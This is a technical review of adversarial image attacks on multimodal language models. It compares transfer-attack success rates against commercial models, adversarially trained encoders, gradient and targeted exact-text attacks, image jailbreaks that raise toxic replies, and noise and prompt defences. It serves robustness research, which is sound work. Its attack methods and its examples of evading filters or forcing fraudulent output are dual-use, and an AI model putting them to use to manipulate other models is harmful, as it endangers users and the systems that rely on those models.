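The broadest comparison is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026). It covers eight attacks on six commercial models, with 1,000 pairs of photographs and target pictures per model. Seven of the attacks used the same five surrogate encoders and a budget of 16/255. The team also ran the three strongest attacks on five newer models in August 2026.

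The attacks differ mainly in how they compare the two pictures. Chain of Attack uses captions as well as images, and M-Attack compares cropped regions. MPCAttack, from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), combines encoders trained in different ways. The new method, IAU-FOA, also matches parts of one picture with parts of the other.

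| Targeted success, % | Chain of Attack | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.1 | 30.9 | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 | 53.5 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
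| **Average of the six** | 0.1 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| **Average of the five** | – | – | 41.7 | 45.2 | 66.7 |

Jia and colleagues ran their rivals' attacks themselves, which could favour their own method, but other teams got similar figures for the older attacks. M-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 21.9% of cases here. It reached 23.0% for Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, and 23.4% for Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. (Xiaojun Jia is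 an author of the first two studies but not of the third.)

The near-zero results for Chain of Attack are harder to explain. Li and colleagues attribute them to its reliance on one lightweight surrogate, but Jia and colleagues report giving it the same five surrogates as the other attacks, and it still failed, even on open models such as LLaVA-1.6 (0.4%).

### How a fixed attack set ages

Suppose a benchmark scored GPT-5.4 by the share of targeted attacks it resists. With the same photographs and budget, the model would score 0.999 on images from Chain of Attack, 0.781 on those from M-Attack and 0.328 on those from IAU-FOA.

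Like any accuracy measured under attack, such a score is only an upper limit, and it can become badly outdated. In an extreme example, Yuan and colleagues re-ran the 2023 method of Zhao and colleagues with twice the original budget, and it succeeded at most once in 100 attempts against each of six commercial models. All six would now appear almost perfectly resistant on a benchmark that had stored images made with that method in 2023.

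Switching to a newer attack also raises success rates more for some models than for others. Moving from MPCAttack to IAU-FOA adds 24 to 31 percentage points for the five GPT models and only 7 to 12 for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-5.4's attack success rate is 33 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8's under MPCAttack, but only 15 points lower under IAU-FOA. The gap inevitably narrows somewhat as success rates approach 100%, but a buyer who relied on the older test would still have overestimated the difference.

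The choice of image pairs also has a large effect. Jia and colleagues used only 100 pairs per model to test individual components and defences. IAU-FOA succeeded on average 85.5% of the time on those pairs, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also did about ten points better on the smaller set, so it was evidently easier to attack. A benchmark that drew its images from those 100 pairs would underestimate every model's resistance by about ten points.

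Differences in what the attacker may change can matter even more. AdvDiffVLM, which alters images with an image generator, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27.7% of cases in Jia and colleagues' comparison and 1.0% in Yuan and colleagues'. Jia and colleagues exempted it from the 16/255 budget, while Yuan and colleagues report the same budget for all attacks. This is probably the main reason for the gap, although the 1.0% figure is based on only 100 pairs.

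### The order of models changes less

For the six models with results for all eight attacks, M-Attack and IAU-FOA produce similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the two Gemini models hold different positions in the two rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation this high would occur about once in 34 times. MPCAttack produces the same ranking as IAU-FOA.

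Adding the five newer models strengthens the finding. Across all eleven models, the IAU-FOA results have a rank correlation of 0.97 with those for MPCAttack and 0.85 with those for M-Attack-v2. The MPCAttack results alone would have predicted very well which models best resist the newer IAU-FOA.

However, much of this agreement is about which developers' models resist best. Under all three attacks, each of the five GPT models resists better than every Claude and Gemini model. Models from one company may share an encoder or similar training, so the eleven models aren't eleven independent tests. Two unrelated attacks would rank three companies in the same order one time in six by chance.

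The attacks also share their surrogates, photographs, target pictures and judge, and all of them pull an image's features towards those of a target. So a pair of pictures that is easy for one attack is probably easy for the others. The correlations therefore show that one test predicts another within a single family of attacks.

Even within the family, one attack's results sometimes fail to predict another's. Across the six models, the success rates of FOA, the direct predecessor of IAU-FOA, have a rank correlation of only 0.54 with those of IAU-FOA. FOA succeeds between 34% and 35% of the time on GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models. These differences are within sampling error, so chance determines the models' order. AdvDiffVLM, which uses a different method and budget, has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with IAU-FOA. It succeeds least often against the two Gemini models, which are among the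 easiest for IAU-FOA.

### Where the judge draws the line

The 0.5 threshold is a convention, and moving it greatly changes the success rate. Yuan and colleagues developed FRA-Attack in May 2026 and reported its results at four thresholds.

| FRA-Attack success, %, by threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
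| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |

The attack succeeds on GPT-5.4 in nearly half of all cases at the default threshold, but in about one in 26 at a threshold of 0.9. The ranking of the models changes much less, with a correlation of 0.93 between the rankings at 0.5 and 0.9.

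The right threshold depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker trying to get a photograph of a weapon past an automatic filter may only need the model to report a kitchen appliance, and a rating of 0.5 would be enough. A fraudster who wants the model to read a particular sum from a cheque needs every digit to be correct, and even a rating of 0.9 might not guarantee that. None of the attacks in the table above was scored on such exact content. Yuan and colleagues tested only descriptions of photographs, and they warn that their method isn't designed for images full of text.

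The researchers also checked the judge with a keyword count on 100 pairs. GPT-4o listed up to three main nouns from the description of the target picture, and they looked for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the altered photograph. At least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's, while all of them appeared in 20% and 28%, respectively. The attack often transfers the general subject of the target picture but much less often all its main objects.

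Results for one open model, Gemma 3 27B, suggest a flaw in the scoring rule. Four weak older attacks that succeeded at most 2% of the time on every other model reached 9 to 16% on Gemma. At the 0.9 threshold, the 2023 attack scored 10.0% on Gemma and the far stronger FRA-Attack scored 9.5%, so most of Gemma's successes at that threshold probably have nothing to do with the attack. The judge compares two descriptions from the same model and isn't given the pictures, so it would count an attack as successful if the model gave the same vague or failed reply to both. The paper doesn't report a test with unaltered photographs, which would show how often this happens.

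### A wrong description and the chosen one

Li and colleagues measured both targeted and untargeted success on the same eight models, using photographs from ImageNet and from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned pictures. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and counted an untargeted attack as successful when the descriptions of the original and altered photographs had a similarity below 0.5.

| MPCAttack success, % | ImageNet: untargeted | ImageNet: targeted | Flickr30K: untargeted | Flickr30K: targeted |
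|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 88.0 | 54.5 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 78.4 | 61.8 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 97.6 | 78.9 | 38.0 | 12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7 | 8.2 | 65.2 | 15.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 99.1 | 88.7 | 63.0 | 33.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.3 | 73.9 | 92.5 | 46.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 85.1 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 5.2 |

Targeted success is lower than untargeted success for every model on both sets. Across the four commercial models, targeted attacks succeed 63% of the time on average on ImageNet, compared with 91% for untargeted attacks. On Flickr30K, the averages are 19% and 55%. The two sets should be considered separately because both the pictures and the scoring differ. For Flickr30K, the judge compared the replies with captions written by people, and each picture has five captions that stress different things. Li and colleagues suggest that this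 lowered the success rates.

Models that resist this attack in the untargeted sense also tend to resist it in the targeted sense. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of success is 0.71 on ImageNet (95% interval 0.02 to 0.94) and 0.83 on Flickr30K (0.31 to 0.97). Both results come from one attack method, so they don't show that resistance to a different untargeted attack, such as the random noise in B-AVIBench, would predict resistance to targeted attacks.

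The level of targeted success is much harder to predict. On ImageNet, GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL both have untargeted rates of about 85%, but the attacker gets the chosen subject from GLM 58% of the time and from Qwen only 33%. Four of the eight models have untargeted rates between 98.7% and 99.3%, but their targeted rates range from 73.9% to 88.7%.

The Claude 3.5 results show a further problem with the untargeted measure. On ImageNet, Chain of Attack and another weak attack, AnyAttack, almost never made any commercial model describe the target's subject. Yet their untargeted success rates were 36% and 42% on Claude 3.5, compared with 5 to 13% on the other three models. Claude 3.5 may have described the same picture differently each time, or the noise may have changed its descriptions without moving them towards the target. Testing it on unaltered photographs would distinguish the two explanations.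 If inconsistent descriptions are the cause, they would also lower the targeted rate, because that rate depends on the model's own description of the target picture.

The gap between the two measures has led some researchers to prefer untargeted tests. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* argues that choosing a target in advance restricts the search and so understates how badly an attacker could disrupt a model. Its example is an attack that changed "apple" to "food" but left the rest of a caption's meaning intact. The objection is sound if the aim is to find the worst loss of accuracy. But an attacker with a specific goal needs the model to produce a particular output, so an untargeted success rate of 99% overstates the danger of that kind of attack.

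### Is a change of 16/255 visible?

The 2026 studies let an attack change each colour value by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range, which is twice the budget that Zhao and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues tried several budgets on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 100 pairs each. FRA-Attack's average success rate was 60% at 16/255 but less than half that, 28%, at the earlier limit of 8/255. It was 4% at 4/255 and 80% at 32/255.

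There is little evidence on how visible the alterations are. Yuan and colleagues describe the altered images as indistinguishable from the originals, and Wang and colleagues judge by eye that the attacks limited to 16/255 produce images of comparable quality. Jia and colleagues measured image quality, but only for three examples. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, averaged 0.77. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. That is less than a third of the strongest Gaussian noise in VLM-RobustBench, but a careful viewer might well notice it in a clear sky or on a plain wall.

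Zhao and colleagues recommended a budget of 8/255 as a compromise between image quality and effect on the reply. In their tests on UniDiffuser, larger budgets made the picture worse while the effect on the reply levelled off. Faint visible grain would not stop the attack if software reads the uploaded pictures and no person looks at them.

The alterations are also fairly easy to damage. When Yuan and colleagues applied a light blur to the images before showing them to the models, FRA-Attack's success fell from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4 and from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6. IAU-FOA held up better against a different set of filters. Its average success on the easier 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 58.7% after the most effective filter, a neural network trained to clean images. Neither team reports preparing its images to withstand the filters. An adaptive attacker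 would do so, so these figures may overstate how well the filters work.

### Are newer models more resistant?

Wang and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of the three companies with the same attacks. PRAF-Attack is their own method.

| Targeted success, %, older → newer model | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 87.9 → 38.3 | 92.5 → 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 → Gemini 3.1 | 72.9 → 62.5 | 81.3 → 70.2 |
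| Claude 4.6 → Claude 4.7 | 67.1 → 72.4 | 69.2 → 76.5 |

The newer GPT and Gemini models resisted both attacks better, and the newer Claude model resisted them worse. GPT improved by 50 points under MPCAttack but only 32 under PRAF-Attack, so a benchmark that kept using MPCAttack, the older attack, would overstate GPT's progress.

The August results of Jia and colleagues are also mixed. All three GPT-5.6 models resisted IAU-FOA 8 to 14 points better than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 7 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did about 4 points worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the companies has published enough about its image encoders to show whether these changes come from deliberate defences or from changes in how closely the encoders resemble the surrogates.

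Yuan and colleagues ran FRA-Attack on versions of three models that reason before they answer, and the extra reasoning changed its success rate by less than 3 points in each case. They infer that the damage happens when the model perceives the image, so later reasoning starts from false evidence.

The robustness of a company's earlier models is also a poor guide to that of its later ones. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, Claude 3.5 was the hardest commercial model to steer. MPCAttack succeeded on it 8% of the time, and on each of the others at least 78% of the time. In the October comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the six models to steer, and the same attack succeeded on it 72% of the time.

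## Attacks with full access to the model: adversarially trained image encoders

A transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate encoders were a poor match for the target. An attacker with the model's weights needs no surrogates, so resistance to such an attacker is much better evidence of robustness.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, Hashmat Malik and two colleagues put eight image encoders into LLaVA, always with the same language model, and attacked each version through its own gradients. An appendix shows that transfer attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. When LLaVA used FARE, one of the robust encoders, images prepared on standard CLIP lowered its caption score from about 117 to 114. Images prepared on FARE itself, with the same perturbation limit of 8/255, lowered it to 19.

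### Training on attacked images

The robust encoders all come from adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to handle the attacked images correctly. As a formula, the developer looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger the worse the answer. The inner part is the attack, which finds the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the harm.

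Adversarial training runs a whole attack at every training step, so it takes a lot of computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to train a large vision-language model this way from scratch (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*). Developers usually fine-tune only the image encoder this way and then put it back into the model.

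Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, a version of this that needs no labels. For each training image $x$, an attack looks for the altered image $z$ whose features differ most from those that the original CLIP produces for $x$:

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Training then adjusts the new encoder $\phi$ to shrink this difference. The encoder's features stay close to CLIP's, so the language model can use them without retraining. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

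Sim-CLIP also keeps its features close to CLIP's. Malik's team argues that this requirement limits how robust an encoder can become, and they tested five encoders trained without it. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are larger encoders, adversarially trained first on a huge collection of web image-text pairs and then on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H had only the first stage of this training. ViT-B/16, a smaller encoder, was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone.

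### A standard attack and a stronger one

For a model that writes text, the loss measures how unlikely the model finds a given answer $y$ with words or word pieces $y_1,\dots,y_T$, given the image $x$ and the prompt $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,p)$$

An untargeted attacker changes the image to raise this loss for a correct caption. A targeted attacker lowers it for a caption of their own choosing. Either can use projected gradient descent, which for the untargeted case repeats the step

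$$x^{(k+1)}=\text{Proj}_\epsilon\big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L})\big)$$

where $\text{Proj}_\epsilon$ trims the result back to the budget. With a badly chosen step size $\alpha$, the attack can overshoot or stall. Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs.

Malik's team first ran APGD for 100 steps against one correct caption per image. They then used a stronger "ensemble" attack, following Schlarmann and colleagues. It runs APGD with several correct captions, sets aside the images the model already does badly on, and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic. Using several captions matters because a model that no longer writes "a man riding a wave" might still write "a surfer in the ocean", which is also correct.

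The caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches several human-written ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. It can exceed 100. The table shows averages for 500 images each from MS-COCO and Flickr30K, with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | APGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
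| Sim-CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| AdvXL-H | image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL-G | image-text pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.2 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | image-text pairs | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | image-text pairs | 100.0 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

(The Sim-CLIP row may be out of date. Malik's team says it retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP to take larger images, like the other encoders. FARE's scores did change, but Sim-CLIP's are identical to those that Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, reported in an earlier version of the work.)

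### The right order and the wrong level

Clean scores predict the results of the ensemble attack poorly. The rank correlation across the eight encoders is 0.21, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.58 to 0.80. The correlation is weak mostly because of standard CLIP, which ranks first on clean images and last under attack. Without it the correlation is 0.82, so among the adversarially trained encoders, those with better clean captions also tended to do better under attack. But a buyer can't tell from a clean score whether an encoder has had adversarial training. CLIP and AdvXLCLIP-H score almost the same on clean images, but under the ensemble attack CLIP scores 1.1 and AdvXLCLIP-H scores 44.2.

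The eight encoders rank in the same order under APGD and the ensemble attack, a rank correlation of 1.00. Some of this agreement is expected, because both attacks use the same images and the ensemble begins with APGD. Still, someone choosing from the APGD results alone would have picked the encoder that was most robust to the ensemble attack.

How much performance a model keeps, however, depends on the attack. FARE keeps 45% of its clean caption score under APGD but 15% under the stronger ensemble attack, while AdvXLCLIP-L keeps 67% and 43%. Anyone who used APGD alone to judge whether FARE was safe to deploy would have overestimated its remaining performance by a factor of three.

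On question answering, even the encoders' ranking isn't completely stable across attacks. FARE and AdvXL-H are nearly tied under APGD, with average accuracies of 25.9% and 25.8% over four datasets. Under the ensemble attack, FARE falls to 14.2% and AdvXL-H only to 21.3%.

A weak attack can also understate an improvement. Malik's team kept the encoder fixed and adversarially trained the rest of LLaVA. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, this raised accuracy on questions from 32.5% to 34.0% under APGD, but from 25.9% to 30.2% under the ensemble attack. It also lowered the clean caption score by about four points. With standard CLIP, the same training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under the ensemble attack.

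### Forcing an exact sentence

The targeted test used 25 MS-COCO images and three captions, including a web link and "Please Reset Your Password", for a total of 75 attempts per encoder at each budget. Malik's team followed the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, who count an attack as successful only if the output contains the attacker's exact text. This rule is far stricter than the one in the studies of commercial models, which accepted a description of roughly the right subject.

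Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks with only 500 steps succeeded much less often, so a tester who used 500 would have thought the model was more robust than it was.

The 2026 paper shows its success rates in a graph, while the 2025 version lists them. Against standard CLIP, all 75 attempts succeeded, even with a budget of 2/255. None succeeded against FARE, Sim-CLIP or AdvXL-G at 4/255. At 8/255, 9 succeeded against FARE, 2 against Sim-CLIP and none against AdvXL-G. (The 2026 paper says that attacks on FARE at 8/255 were largely successful, which doesn't fit a rate of 12%. The retrained FARE may be weaker.)

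In the same 2025 experiments, under the untargeted ensemble attack at 8/255, AdvXL-G scored 47 on MS-COCO captions, FARE 18, Sim-CLIP 15 and CLIP 2. This ranking matches the one under targeted attack except that FARE and Sim-CLIP change places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With four encoders, two unrelated tests would agree at least this well by chance one time in six. The swap means little because it depends on a handful of successes on 25 images, and Sim-CLIP was already slightly ahead of FARE on untargeted question answering.

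Schlarmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison with six target texts. It included TeCoA, an older method that fine-tunes CLIP using ImageNet's labels. The number after each name is the budget used in training.

| Encoder | Average score, untargeted attack at 4/255 | Targeted successes at 4/255, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.0 | 150 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 19.0 | 5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 20.1 | 3 |
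| TeCoA, 4/255 | 24.0 | 0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 26.3 | 0 |

The two rankings agree, apart from the tie at zero. The differences among the four robust encoders are again tiny, so only the gap between standard CLIP and the rest is firm in both experiments. An untargeted gradient attack identified the encoder that a targeted attacker could control completely.

Untargeted results are a much weaker guide to how often a targeted attack succeeds on a robust encoder. The untargeted attack at 8/255 cut FARE's MS-COCO caption score by 85%, but the targeted attack produced the exact text only 12% of the time. Targeted attacks that fail can still make captions less accurate. On the images in the targeted test, FARE's average caption score fell to 54 at 8/255, compared with 110 for AdvXL-G. In one example from the 2026 paper, the attack didn't produce the chosen sentence, but the model with FARE described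 a box of doughnuts as "a box with a rose and a heart on it", which would still have misled a user.

If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 75 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The attempts share 25 images, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### A cheap test built to predict

Building a new LLaVA around every candidate encoder takes a lot of computation. Malik's team therefore designed a check to predict which robust encoders are worth the effort. They fit a single linear map $W$ on ImageNet pictures, so that the features of a robust encoder $\phi_r$ point in the same direction as CLIP's features $\phi_c$:

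$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x),\,W\phi_r(x)\big)\big]$$

After this alignment, they can classify a picture by comparing its features with CLIP's features for the name of each class. They attack the pictures with ten steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 1/255 and measure the accuracy that remains. An encoder that does well has features that are robust and easy to translate into CLIP's, which suggests a language model could learn to use them.

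AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did much better on this check than four encoders with adversarial training on ImageNet alone. They also did better in LLaVA, scoring 32.9 and 34.4 on captions under the ensemble attack, compared with 7.3 for ViT-B/16. The paper doesn't report LLaVA results for the other three weaker encoders, and the published check doesn't include FARE, Sim-CLIP or the AdvXLCLIP encoders. The check's prediction was right for the three robust encoders with results on both tests, which is encouraging, but three encoders are too few to show how reliable it is.

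ViT-B/16 did worse than FARE on both captions and questions under the ensemble attack, so its robustness on ImageNet did not carry over well to these tasks. Its poor captions on clean images explain part of the gap. Under the ensemble attack, it kept 13% of its clean caption score, about the same share as Sim-CLIP (13%) and FARE (15%).

Malik's team concludes that adversarial training on image-text pairs is the critical factor and that size alone is not enough. AdvXLCLIP-L supports the first claim. It has about 300 million parameters and beats both AdvXL-H, with 632 million, and AdvXL-G, with about a billion. The second claim is harder to establish, because ViT-B/16 is small and was trained on comparatively little data. A fair test would need a large encoder adversarially trained on a huge collection of images without text, which the study does not include.

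### What else the new encoder changes

An encoder that resists gradient attacks might also be more robust to ordinary image corruption and to jailbreaks. The appendix to the 2026 paper has results on both. For corruption, Malik's team used the 15 types in ImageNet-C, each at five levels of severity, and measured the share of the score lost between the mildest level and the strongest. The table averages these losses over the 15 types.

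| Encoder | Captions under ensemble attack | Loss to damage: captions | Loss to damage: VQA-v2 questions | Toxic replies, 16/255 | Toxic replies, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1 | 24% | 13% | 573 | 541 |
| FARE | 13.0 | 52% | 18% | 274 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 11.2 | 49% | 18% | 238 | 454 |
| AdvXL-G | 34.4 | 34% | 14% | – | – |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 41.6 | 36% | 14% | 217 | 271 |

Standard CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, but it loses the least performance of the five encoders when images have ordinary damage. Fine-tuning it into FARE or Sim-CLIP roughly doubles the drop in captioning performance. The AdvXL encoders lose less than those two but more than CLIP, although their gap with CLIP is small on question answering. Across the five encoders, the rank correlation between resistance to the ensemble attack and resistance to ordinary damage on captioning is −0.2.

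Losses differ widely between types of damage, which the averages don't show. The strongest contrast reduction lowers the caption score by at least 94% with every adversarially trained encoder and by 31% with CLIP. JPEG compression lowers it more with CLIP (11%) than with the adversarially trained encoders (2 to 8%). All these figures exclude any loss between the clean image and the mildest damage, so they are an incomplete measure of robustness.

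For the jailbreak test, the researchers optimised an image to make a set of 66 derogatory sentences more likely. They then showed it to the model with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic replies. At 16/255, every robust encoder more than halved the count. At 128/255, half of the whole pixel range, FARE did worse than standard CLIP, and AdvXLCLIP-L still halved the count. (The paper also reports results for 64/255, but several rows repeat figures that the 2025 version gave for 128/255, one of them for a different encoder. Those results are unreliable.)

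A robust encoder removes the effect of the perturbation but does not make the language model less likely to answer harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts with an unaltered image, and it complied with 12 to 14 of them, depending on the encoder. An attack at 16/255 raised the count to 24 with standard CLIP but only to 14 or 15 with the robust encoders.

Adversarially trained encoders help less when the harmful content is plainly visible. In tests by Malik and colleagues in 2025, HADES, an attack that writes harmful words into the picture and adds a harmful image, succeeded 62% of the time with standard CLIP, 56% with FARE and Sim-CLIP, and 45 to 48% with the AdvXL encoders. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) includes FARE and TeCoA encoders in its tests of misleading words and unusual photographs.

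Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one can preserve performance on clean images but lose most of the robustness. A LLaVA with both AdvXL-G and standard CLIP matched CLIP's score on clean images, an average of 85.5 over two captioning sets and one set of questions. Under APGD at 8/255, its score fell to 8.0, compared with 43.5 for AdvXL-G alone. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, showed that attacking one encoder can be enough. When they paired CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, and altered only the image given to DINOv2, the MS-COCO caption score fell from 114 to 6.

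### A defence made of words

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also proposed changing the prompt as a defence, which requires almost no extra resources. Before asking LLaVA for a caption, they told it that the image could be adversarially perturbed, or they added a random sentence or a random string of characters. The table shows MS-COCO caption scores for LLaVA-7B at 8/255.

| Prompt | Clean | APGD |
|---|---|---|
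| Original | 119.0 | 12.5 |
| "Could be" perturbed | 112.8 | 91.5 |
| "Being" perturbed | 64.1 | 54.1 |
| Random sentence | 108.0 | 88.5 |
| Random string | 120.9 | 94.6 |

They suggest that the model attends more to its inputs when they are hard to connect. But meaningless characters worked slightly better than a warning, which points to a simpler explanation. The perturbations were probably fitted to the original prompt, so almost any change of wording made them less effective. If so, the model was no more robust than before, and an attacker who knew the new prompt could fit the perturbation to that prompt instead.

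Malik and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with the ensemble attack. At 8/255, the same changes of wording raised standard CLIP's score from 2.0 to at most 3.1. With AdvXL-G, a random sentence raised the score from 46.6 to 58.2, so rewording still helped a model that was already robust. Even this gain may overstate the benefit, since the 2026 paper warns that an attacker who knows the modified prompt could get around it.

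Some of the 2024 results show signs of an attack that didn't work properly. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack should never do less harm when its budget grows. But with a higher-resolution CLIP encoder, accuracy under APGD on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, rose from 9.3% at 8/255 to 27.5% at 16/255. At 4/255, APGD also left a higher MS-COCO caption score than ordinary projected gradient descent (30.2 compared with 18.5), although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

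The same paper concludes that a larger language model doesn't make LLaVA more robust, but two of its three comparisons contain copied numbers. At a budget of 4/255, the 13-billion-parameter model's results under a weak one-step attack are identical to its clean results, and its results under the two stronger attacks match the 7-billion-parameter model's with one exception. At 16/255, the two models' results under the stronger attacks are again the same, except that two pairs of values are swapped between the attacks. Only the comparison at 8/255 has separate figures for the larger model. Under APGD at that budget, it does better than the smaller model on three of the six datasets and worse on the other three. This fits the conclusion, but supports it much less than results at three budgets would have.

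### Noise, and an attacker who expects it

A defence that adds random noise to each incoming picture is harder to evaluate. Adversarial perturbations depend on precise pixel values, so noise can disrupt them while leaving a clean picture readable. When Malik's team added noise, the cosine similarity between standard CLIP's features for an attacked picture and for the clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With their most robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 and hardly changed.

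An attacker who optimises a single noise-free picture will underestimate the difficulty and fail. The remedy is to average the loss over many random draws of noise $\eta_k$ and look for a perturbation that works on most of them:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta+\eta_k)$$

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Malik's team built it into the ensemble attack, using noise of the same strength as the defence. Standard CLIP with added noise still performed about as well as some robust encoders.

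The paper's description of noise as a practical "black-box" defence is misleading because the attacker in these tests has the model's weights and gradients, but not full knowledge of what happens to the picture before the model sees it. Malik's team says the improvement from noise does not extend to fully adaptive attackers, the kind Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide tells defenders to assume.

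## Misleading words and unusual photographs: the 2026 audit of CLIP-based models

Adversarially trained encoders resist changes that are too small to see. In a typographic attack, the attacker instead adds visible text to the scene, such as a sticky note with the word "taxi" next to a clock. The attack succeeds if the model reports a taxi, the output the attacker chose.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with sentences. For each possible label $k$ there is a sentence $t_k$, such as "a photo of a clock", and CLIP picks the label whose sentence has the most similar features:

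$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\psi$ is the text encoder. The written word "taxi" moves $\phi(x)$ towards the features of "a photo of a taxi". *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this effect to particular attention heads in the second half of the encoder's layers. Attention heads are the components that pass information between parts of a picture. Switching these particular heads off improved results on pictures with misleading words by up to 22% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%.

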